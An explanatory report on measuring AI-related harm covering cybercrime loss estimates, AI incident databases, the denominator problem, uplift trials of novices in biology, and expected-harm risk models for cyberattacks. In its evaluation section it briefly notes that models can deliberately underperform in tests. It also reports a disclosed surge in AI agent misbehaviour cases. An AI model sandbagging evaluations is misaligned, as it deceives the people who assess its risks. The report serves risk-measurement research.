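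This argument is easy to overstate, because much of the error is the same every year. If 32 is the wrong multiplier for extending British losses to the world, it is wrong in both 2025 and 2026, and it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's estimate by the other's. Repeating the same survey can therefore reveal a change much smaller than the uncertainty in the total.

The British survey is too small to detect a 20% change. Going by its percentages, only about 150 of the 2,180 firms suffered a bad outcome. A rise to 180 the following year would be a 20% increase, but two samples of this size can differ by 30 victims through chance alone. The average loss is even less stable. Fewer than 80 large firms provided cost data, and "large" covers everything from 250 employees to more than 100,000, so one very large firm could shift the average.

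Including defence spending in the damage from cybercrime creates another difficulty. Suppose alarming news about AI leads companies to spend an extra $100 billion on security. The measured damage rises by 20% even though thieves have stolen no more than before, and if the security works, thefts fall. Analysts should therefore publish the parts of a baseline as well as the total.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody will detect AI's effect in the total damage from crime. They propose choosing a representative set of crimes and tracking signs of AI use in each, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in whom scam gangs recruit. A standing panel of experts would judge from time to time whether AI had raised the damage by an agreed amount.

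### What each kind of record misses

Every source of data on harm leaves something out, and what it leaves out can change from year to year.

| Source | Main strength | What it misses | How it can create a false trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Include crimes that nobody reported | Attacks that victims haven't noticed; rare, enormous losses | Small samples and reworded questions |
| Police complaints | Many cases, with dates and sums | Most victims | Publicity or an easier form brings in more complaints |
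| Insurance claims | Somebody has checked the loss | Uninsured victims, small losses and excluded risks | Insurers change what they cover |
| Company disclosures | Can explain the technical cause | Whatever the company prefers not to write down | A new law or a change of policy |
| News-based incident databases | Show new kinds of harm early | Ordinary cases and places with little press coverage | Journalists or editors take more interest |

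Records of the harm have large gaps. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said that in 2016 only 10% to 12% of American victims had filed a complaint, and British estimates of reporting are similar. Surveys capture more of the harm, but a firm can't report an intrusion it hasn't found. In one campaign, which the US government attributes to China, hackers stayed inside some American networks for at least five years. Victims also tend to state their loss before a bank or insurer reimburses any of it, which overstates their final loss.

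Insurers have a financial reason to measure losses accurately, but their figures depend on what their policies cover. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) notes that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If regulators agree, claims for AI-related harm could fall the following year even if the harm does not. Interpreting insurers' 2026 results therefore requires knowing what the policies covered.

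AI companies often know the most about what went wrong, but they have good reasons not to disclose it. A written account of how a product hurt someone is useful evidence if that person sues. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this legal risk as the main reason companies haven't shared incidents the way aviation does. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to contribute records, but after eight years few have. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but don't label it as harm.

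The number of known incidents can jump when companies disclose more. In September 2026, known cases of misbehavior by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) rose within days from "dozens" at OpenAI to tens of thousands across several companies (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relaying reporting by Axios). This increase reflected greater disclosure, not an equally large change in how the agents behaved. Most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the companies.

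### Counting AI incidents

Most of these records cover harm from every cause, but the AI Incident Database is meant to cover only harm involving AI. Its editors collect news stories and group those about the same event into one record. Voice&Data reports 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved faked voices, videos or images of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The two totals for 2025 probably differ because the editors keep adding events from past years.

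In an interview for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, attributes the rise in recorded incidents partly to closer media scrutiny of AI. He adds that journalists cover only some incidents and that only some of those reach the database. So the count is certainly too low, but its growth may overstate the real increase in incidents.

The pace in 2026 looks faster again. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors had reached record 1361 by the end of January. By about 21 September, the newest record on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697. That is 336 new records in less than eight months, nearly as many as the incidents counted for all of 2025. But records are numbered in the order the editors add them, and the events they describe may be much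 older. The editors added 148 records between May and July 2026. Only about a third of the first 122 describe events dated to those months, and one describes an event dated 2020.

In the August edition of the roundup, Atherton explains how such a batch arises. Reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 new records on political manipulation concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search found real incidents that the international press had ignored, but it does not show whether political manipulation grew that summer. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

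Each record also adds one to the total, however much harm it describes. In the same batch, one covers scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a couple for money. Another covers an automated system at the chat service Discord that wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and a third covers a network of investment scams spread over 15,500 web domains. Researchers at MIT try to correct for these differences by having a language model rate the severity of every incident on 13 types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* still describes the trends as only indicative, because people submit reports voluntarily.

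A different collection method gives a very different count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news stories in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

Incident databases are good for proving that a type of harm exists and showing how it happens, but they are a poor baseline for common crimes. The AI Incident Database lists 132 cases of AI-related fraud for 2025, while the FBI received about 256,000 complaints involving financial loss in 2024, whether or not AI was used. If even 1% of those complaints involved AI, the database would contain only a small fraction of AI-related fraud cases.

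### The denominator problem

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems had become more dangerous to use, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use them. Santoro calls this the denominator problem. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much.

Suppose people use a medical chatbot 100 million times in one year and 300 million times in the next.

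| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 200 | 300 | Up 50% |
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million | Tripled |
| Incidents per million uses | 2 | 1 | Halved |

If a chatbot's rate of harm per question halves while its use more than doubles, it harms more people in total. Its developer could announce that it is twice as safe while a newspaper reported that it harmed 100 more people, and both would be correct. The rate is useful to someone deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question, but a government planning for the victims needs the count.

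Comparisons between products need the same correction. Voice&Data reports that ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 2025 incidents, while Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. If ChatGPT had ten times as many users as one of the others, its incident rate per user would be about a third of that product's. The article gives no usage figures, and most of the incidents named no product, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which chatbot is safest.

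Companies record the miles their driverless cars drive, so the denominator is easy to find, and American regulators require them to report crashes. Most other uses of AI have no comparable records. Nobody keeps a register of faked videos, and it isn't clear whether to count the videos, the people who see them or the occasions when one could do damage. Nearly every large American company uses software to sort job applications, but employers don't have to reveal how many decisions it affects.

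Sometimes there are several reasonable denominators. A hospital could divide harmful errors by the number of outputs its AI systems produce, by the number of AI recommendations that a doctor acts on or rejects, or by the number of patients whose care involved AI. The choice can determine whether the error rate rises or falls. For example, a hospital group might treat 100,000 patients with the help of AI each year. In the first year, its systems produce 1 million outputs and 30 harmful errors. In the second year, the software runs more checks in the background, and the group records 3 million outputs and 45 harmful errors. Errors per output have halved, but errors per patient have risen by 50%.

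Here the rate per patient is the better guide to safety, because background checks that no doctor reads can't help or hurt anyone. The company selling the software would probably prefer the rate per check. Santoro favours none of the three rates outright, but points out that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their record systems marked them, which most don't yet do. To learn whether AI caused the errors, a hospital would still need to compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors didn't use it.

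The choice of denominator can also make two accurate statements about incidents seem contradictory. The OECD observes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends as much on the amount of other AI news as on the harm. If companies launched twice as many products and journalists wrote about all of them, the share would fall even if the same number of people were hurt.

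### When the reporting changes

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw count mixes together. They are the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use, and the likelihood that someone notices and reports the harm. The recorded number is roughly the three multiplied together:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

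A new legal duty to report harm abruptly changes the share of cases the authorities hear about. Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in a country one year, and the authorities hear of 10% of the cases, or 100. The next year, a law requires companies to report harm, and the authorities hear of 40%. If the number of people harmed falls to 800 that year, the official count still rises to 320. Recorded harm has more than tripled, although actual harm fell by a fifth.

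Governments are starting to require companies to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's law cover only the most serious ones, and McGregor describes a June 2026 bill in the US Congress that would prepare for federal reporting. If a regulator later lowers the reporting threshold from deaths to serious injuries, the count of reported incidents will rise again.

A new category can also raise the recorded count without a single additional report. If a fraud office receives 10,000 complaints every year and adds a box marked "AI involved" to its form, the number of AI frauds on record may go from zero to 800. Just as many victims of AI fraud may have complained the year before, when the form had no such box. The count may keep rising for several years as the public and the police learn to use the box. The same could happen with the FBI's new figures for AI-related fraud.

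Reporting delays distort counts in the other direction. If editors record only 60% of a season's incidents by the end of that season, the latest point on the graph will always be 40% too low, and a steady level of harm will look like a recent improvement. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses their methods to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be recorded, and adjusts for rough measures of AI use. The paper notes that its source, the AI Incident Database, contains too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones, so the analysis describes patterns of reporting rather than the true frequency of harm.

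A simpler remedy, where an authority controls its own records, is to keep the old count going for at least a year after the rules change. In the example with the new law, the authorities could mark which of the 320 cases would have reached them without it. If the old channels still pick up 10% of cases, that count would be 80, down 20% from the previous year's 100, even though the new total is higher.

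## Testing whether a new AI capability helps people do harm

Researchers test what a new model can do, and what people can do with its help, to find out whether it makes a difference before that difference would appear in records of harm. The results can be hard to interpret. Two studies of biology novices from February 2026 both used AI models from 2025. In one, AI made novices about three and a half times as accurate. In the other, slightly fewer novices succeeded with AI than without it.

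### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence from the furthest from actual harm to the closest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Whether a model has a piece of knowledge or a skill | Whether a person could make use of it |
| Tests of AI agents in simulated environments | Whether a model can complete a series of steps by itself | Whether those steps would work on real equipment or against real defenders |
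| Trials of people with and without AI | How much AI changes what people achieve | Whether anyone will attempt harm, or how well a more determined group would do |
| Observed misuse | That somebody has used AI in a real attempt | How many attempts nobody noticed, or what the attacker could have done without AI |

Testers can run benchmarks quickly and repeat them on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, a prominent biology benchmark from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and that the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

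Low scores used to be more informative than high ones. A model that knows less than a specialist probably can't replace one, so a poor result helped companies to rule a danger out. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, which can therefore no longer rule much out. High scores alone don't establish danger either. (Even a low score can mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models can deliberately underperform in tests.)

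The questions may also be tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas scientists often face failed experiments and ambiguous images. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data.

Tests of AI agents are somewhat closer to real misuse than question-and-answer tests because the model has to carry out tasks. An agent might operate simulated laboratory equipment or attack a practice computer network. These tests matter more as AI does more of the work, because the user's lack of skill then limits the result less. However, a simulation includes only the obstacles its designers thought of.

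Many companies also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce dangerous material. Vaccaro and colleagues object that testers usually stop once the model produces it, and seldom check whether somebody could use the material or could have found it with a web search.

Observed misuse, such as the AI-assisted exploit that Google found in May 2026, is the last kind of evidence to arrive. An analyst can reasonably wait for it when the risk is card fraud, but nobody would want to wait for an engineered epidemic. Trials with people are therefore the best early evidence on human misuse, although they are slow, expensive and easy to misread.

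### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but their access to AI, so the main other explanation for any difference in their results is chance.

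Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The tasks used no disease-causing organisms, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

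Before the work began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three. The table lists this result first, then the results for each task.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
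| Core: growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Other: measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Other: handling small volumes of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The interval for the main measure is especially wide, compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

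There are still signs that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of all participants, because leaving out the people who quit partly undoes the random assignment.

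Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so these results are far from independent. Finally, the team combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after the main result was in, so the estimate is a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

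### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people in the whole trial completed the three core ones.

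Suppose AI had doubled the success rate and the trial had shown exactly that, with five successes in the internet group and ten in the AI group. Hong and colleagues would still have reported no significant difference. If AI made no difference and 15 people succeeded, chance alone would put ten or more of them in the AI group about 14% of the time, and the usual limit for calling a result significant is 5%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

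Chance would also have affected the results, so a real doubling could have produced 13 successes or only seven. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed roughly 350 people per group.

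This doesn't make the trial uninformative. In percentage points, the interval for the main measure runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. An improvement of more than 20 points, which the team had planned for, is therefore very unlikely for these models and participants. (Experts and professional forecasters had also expected a clear benefit.)

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for results like these. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, and they claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size. The interval for the main measure ends at 2.62, so the trial is reassuring to a government worried about a fivefold increase in success, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. An analyst who reads "no significant difference" in a company's safety report needs the top of the interval to judge which effects the data rule out,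 and the phrase is weak evidence of safety without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want safety studies to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that power would take about 440 people per group.

### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. The team came mainly from SecureBio and the American company Scale AI. They used eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and film answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI.

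Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplied by 4.16, they become 4.16 to 19, which is an accuracy of about 18%. The accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times. (It is this figure, and not 4.16, that belongs beside the 1.42 from the laboratory trial.)

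The average hides large differences between tasks, as four of them show.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| The coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

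Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The result therefore shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who have less time. The results on the written questions also came from only ten people, so another ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

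AI gave no measurable advantage on the long design task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find. On another coding task, nobody in either group scored any points.

### How both results can be true

The simplest explanation is that AI is better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Professional scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory, although they use it a great deal, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead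 of any single AI model. Videos probably teach some physical techniques that written instructions can't.

But lack of practical skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, where participants had to make some choices at a computer before any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people as having requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people started the practical work with choices that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. Counting all 56 as having started correctly would put the success rate at 21%.

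So for many participants the attempt had failed before their hands mattered, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice is badly placed to notice. The two studies also punish such errors differently. On a written test, a wrong answer costs one question, but in a laboratory it can waste several weeks. (The reanalysis, as far as it concerns these choices, covers the AI group. It doesn't establish that people with only the internet chose any better.)

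The studies also found that people using AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On a test of basic laboratory techniques, Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On another test, AI alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Novices with AI did better than the best model alone on one general-knowledge test, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

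In the laboratory trial, neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed at growing cells. Uploading images might have helped people diagnose problems, but 40% of the AI group never did so. Knowing which answers to distrust may matter more than asking for more of them, and four hours of training is unlikely to teach people to do that.

The computer-based study is the better guide to planning and analysis, and the laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a novice could carry out the work. An analyst therefore shouldn't average the two or choose the one with the more convenient answer. Neither study covers the whole path to a weapon. The laboratory trial was easier than a real project because Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, and split the work into separate tasks. But a real group could have more than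 eight weeks and more skilled members.

AI may help trained scientists in a different way from novices, so a trial of novices alone could miss a danger that comes mainly from people who already know a good deal. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial designed to examine this difference in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, in which 157 people at different skill levels attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI.

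### Choosing the control group

The control group is a trial's baseline. In both biology studies, the control group could use the internet but not modern AI, not even the AI summaries that search engines now show. A trial would need a control group that uses older AI to isolate the effect of one new model.

Comparing new AI with older AI takes many more participants than comparing it with the internet alone. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 9% with last year's AI and 12% with this year's. Detecting the rise from 6% to 12% with 90% power takes about 390 people per group, while detecting the rise from 9% to 12% takes about 1,800. Few teams could test that many novices in a laboratory, so a trial against older AI would often miss the small increases that cause risk creep.

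The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to do. Hong and colleagues let the internet group read discussion forums but blocked them from posting questions, emailing or messaging. A real novice could ask a knowledgeable friend, and if such help is easy to get, the trial overstates what AI adds. The design task on which everyone received the key paper shows how much one good source can change the result.

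Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI alone on the task. If it does much better than people using it, the people are limiting the results, and the risk could rise quickly once they learn to use it or let it act by itself. Zhang and colleagues could make this comparison because they used a written test, but Hong and colleagues could not because their task required manual work, which a chatbot can't do.

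### How quickly results age

Companies released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's authors. Participants received some of them partway through, so the AI group didn't use the same models throughout. The results appeared six months after the last session. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5. By November 2026, when OpenAI published its new laboratory benchmark, it was testing GPT-6 Astra.

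The model errors that held novices back are also out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several serious errors that mid-2025 models made, and that the newer models cope much better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but it is based on the models' answers, which alone don't show how many more novices would finish the work, because people may still fail at a later step.

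In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Newer evidence on written planning comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published account of the model's tests). In one trial, 33 biologists with PhD-level training planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. They earned 64% of the available points with AI, against 37% with only the internet. The assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. The results suggest that AI now helps experts as well as novices with written planning. It remains unknown whether AI helps either group more in the laboratory than it did in 2025.

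Researchers can still use the internet-only group from an old trial to estimate how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about before the trial. That estimate can help them choose a realistic number of participants for the next trial. They should recruit a new control group, though, because people's familiarity with laboratory tools and online videos changes.

METR proposes running large trials about every six months and benchmarking each new model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, and adding another model is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited participants. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than covering its cost. The laboratory trial took a four-person team more than a year.

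Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the predicted uplift is worrying. The two biology studies show why such predictions need caution. The models of mid-2025 already had excellent benchmark scores, and a prediction based on the computer tasks would have been badly wrong about uplift in the laboratory.

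A six-month cycle also depends on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model has to come before its release.

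## Converting test results into estimates of risk

A trial can show that AI raises the share of people who complete a task involved in a crime, but a government deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know how much harm would follow. That also depends on how many people attempt the crime and how much harm each success causes, which tests of AI models don't measure. Analysts calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the share that succeed and the average harm per success.

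### The expected-harm formula

For one type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the formula as

E[H] = N × P × h

E[H] is the average harm if the same year could happen many times over, N is the number of attempts that year, P is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. The harm that AI adds, over all types of attack, is then

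added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The sign Σ means "add up", the small 1 marks values with AI, and the small 0 marks values at the baseline.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies' payment systems, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. AI then raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%. The expected harm is now $45 million, so AI has added $25 million.

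The extra attempts alone would have added $10 million of harm, and so would the higher success rate alone. The other $5 million arises because the 500 extra attempts also succeed more often. Each change multiplies the harm by 1.5, so $12.5 million can fairly be attributed to each. But a defence that prevented only one of the changes would reduce the harm by $15 million, from $45 million to $30 million.

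The next table shows what happens if one of the guesses is wrong.

| What is really true | Harm with AI | Harm that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every guess is right | $45 million | $25 million |
| AI doesn't raise the success rate, which stays at 2% | $30 million | $10 million |
| AI raises the success rate to 4% | $60 million | $40 million |
| The success rate was already 3% without AI | $45 million | $15 million |
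| Each success costs $2 million, with or without AI | $90 million | $50 million |

An error about AI's effect changes the estimate of added harm by a larger percentage than it changes the estimate of total harm. If AI leaves the success rate at 2%, total harm is a third lower than the analyst thought, but added harm is 60% lower.

Errors also build up within P, because most attacks have several stages and an attacker has to complete them all. If an attack has ten stages and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. If each stage actually succeeds 85% of the time, that falls to 20%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that high confidence in a total requires very high confidence in each input.

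### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method for filling in the formula and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

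The team started with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and cut them to nine scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. The nine range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so a finding that AI helps in most of the nine is weak evidence that it helps with cybercrime in general.

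The second step was to divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Separating the first two shows whether AI attracts new criminals or lets existing ones work faster. The team divided the chance of success further into as many as 14 stages. Narrow stages are easier for experts to assess and easier to match with a test of AI. But a list of stages leaves out routes that nobody thought of, and two experts may imagine different attacks when answering the same question.

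For the third step, the team estimated what every factor would be without AI, using industry figures, past cases and expert review. The scenario they studied most closely involves ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assumed that 10 gangs each attack 200 small companies a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that each success costs about $800,000, mostly for recovery, for a total of $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would earn around $150,000 a year, which seemed plausible. They also tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

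Next, they needed indicators, which are measurements experts could use to judge how much an AI model would help. They examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. Some of the indicators are a poor match for what they are used to estimate. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well an attacker could lock the files. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. The best AI model in SaferAI's study solved 55% of Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejected Cybench as too easy.

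The fifth step, in which experts turn test scores into inputs for the formula, involves the most judgement. For example, the team showed experts five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, it asked how likely a gang would be to complete a certain stage if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. Seeing all the task descriptions together may have encouraged the experts to raise their estimates steadily from one task to the next. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Nine experts each made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, then discussed and revised them. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

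For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also made odd choices. One set a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

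Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. It repeated this 100,000 times to show how widely the possible losses vary.

### What SaferAI's models found

The table gives the yearly damage in the ransomware scenario. The two rows with AI come from the simulated experts.

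| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $102 million, from multiplying the best guesses | – |
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Murray and colleagues compare averages because the most likely value may not show the difference AI makes. The most likely value with late-2025 AI is almost the same as without AI. But with AI, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one, and a few very large losses pull the average far above the most likely value. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

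Average risk rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for email fraud by amateurs. None of the four factors consistently explained the increases, and AI didn't consistently favour unskilled or skilled attackers.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the method caused part of the fall, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimate without AI did. Suppose most attacks cost $1 million but one in 20 costs $20 million, for an average of $1.95 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare expensive attack will put the average at $1 million, and the harm will seem to have almost halved.

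The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and considers the models more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first. That is sensible, but an error like the one about rare attacks can distort comparisons too.

### A calculation for all cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, tries to estimate how much one AI model could add to all cybercrime. It starts from Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year and treats this as the harm without AI, although some of their data date from when criminals already had chatbots. It then divides the total among ten types of attack.

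For each type, the calculation multiplies the extra attempts that AI brings by their chance of success and the harm per success. For example, it assumes that criminals without AI make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details, and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those extra attempts succeed and each success causes $10,000 of harm, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. This estimate is for an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, if the public could use it online.

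Only one test result enters the calculation, and most of the estimate doesn't depend on it. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, so the paper uses a 60% chance of success for two of the ten types. Those two contribute $18 billion. An AI model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from common crimes such as email fraud, and the inputs for those crimes are assumptions.

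The 60% figure is doubtful because the paper also estimates the same chance by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, which gives 8.4%. The paper acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it. With 8.4%, the total would be about $52 billion.

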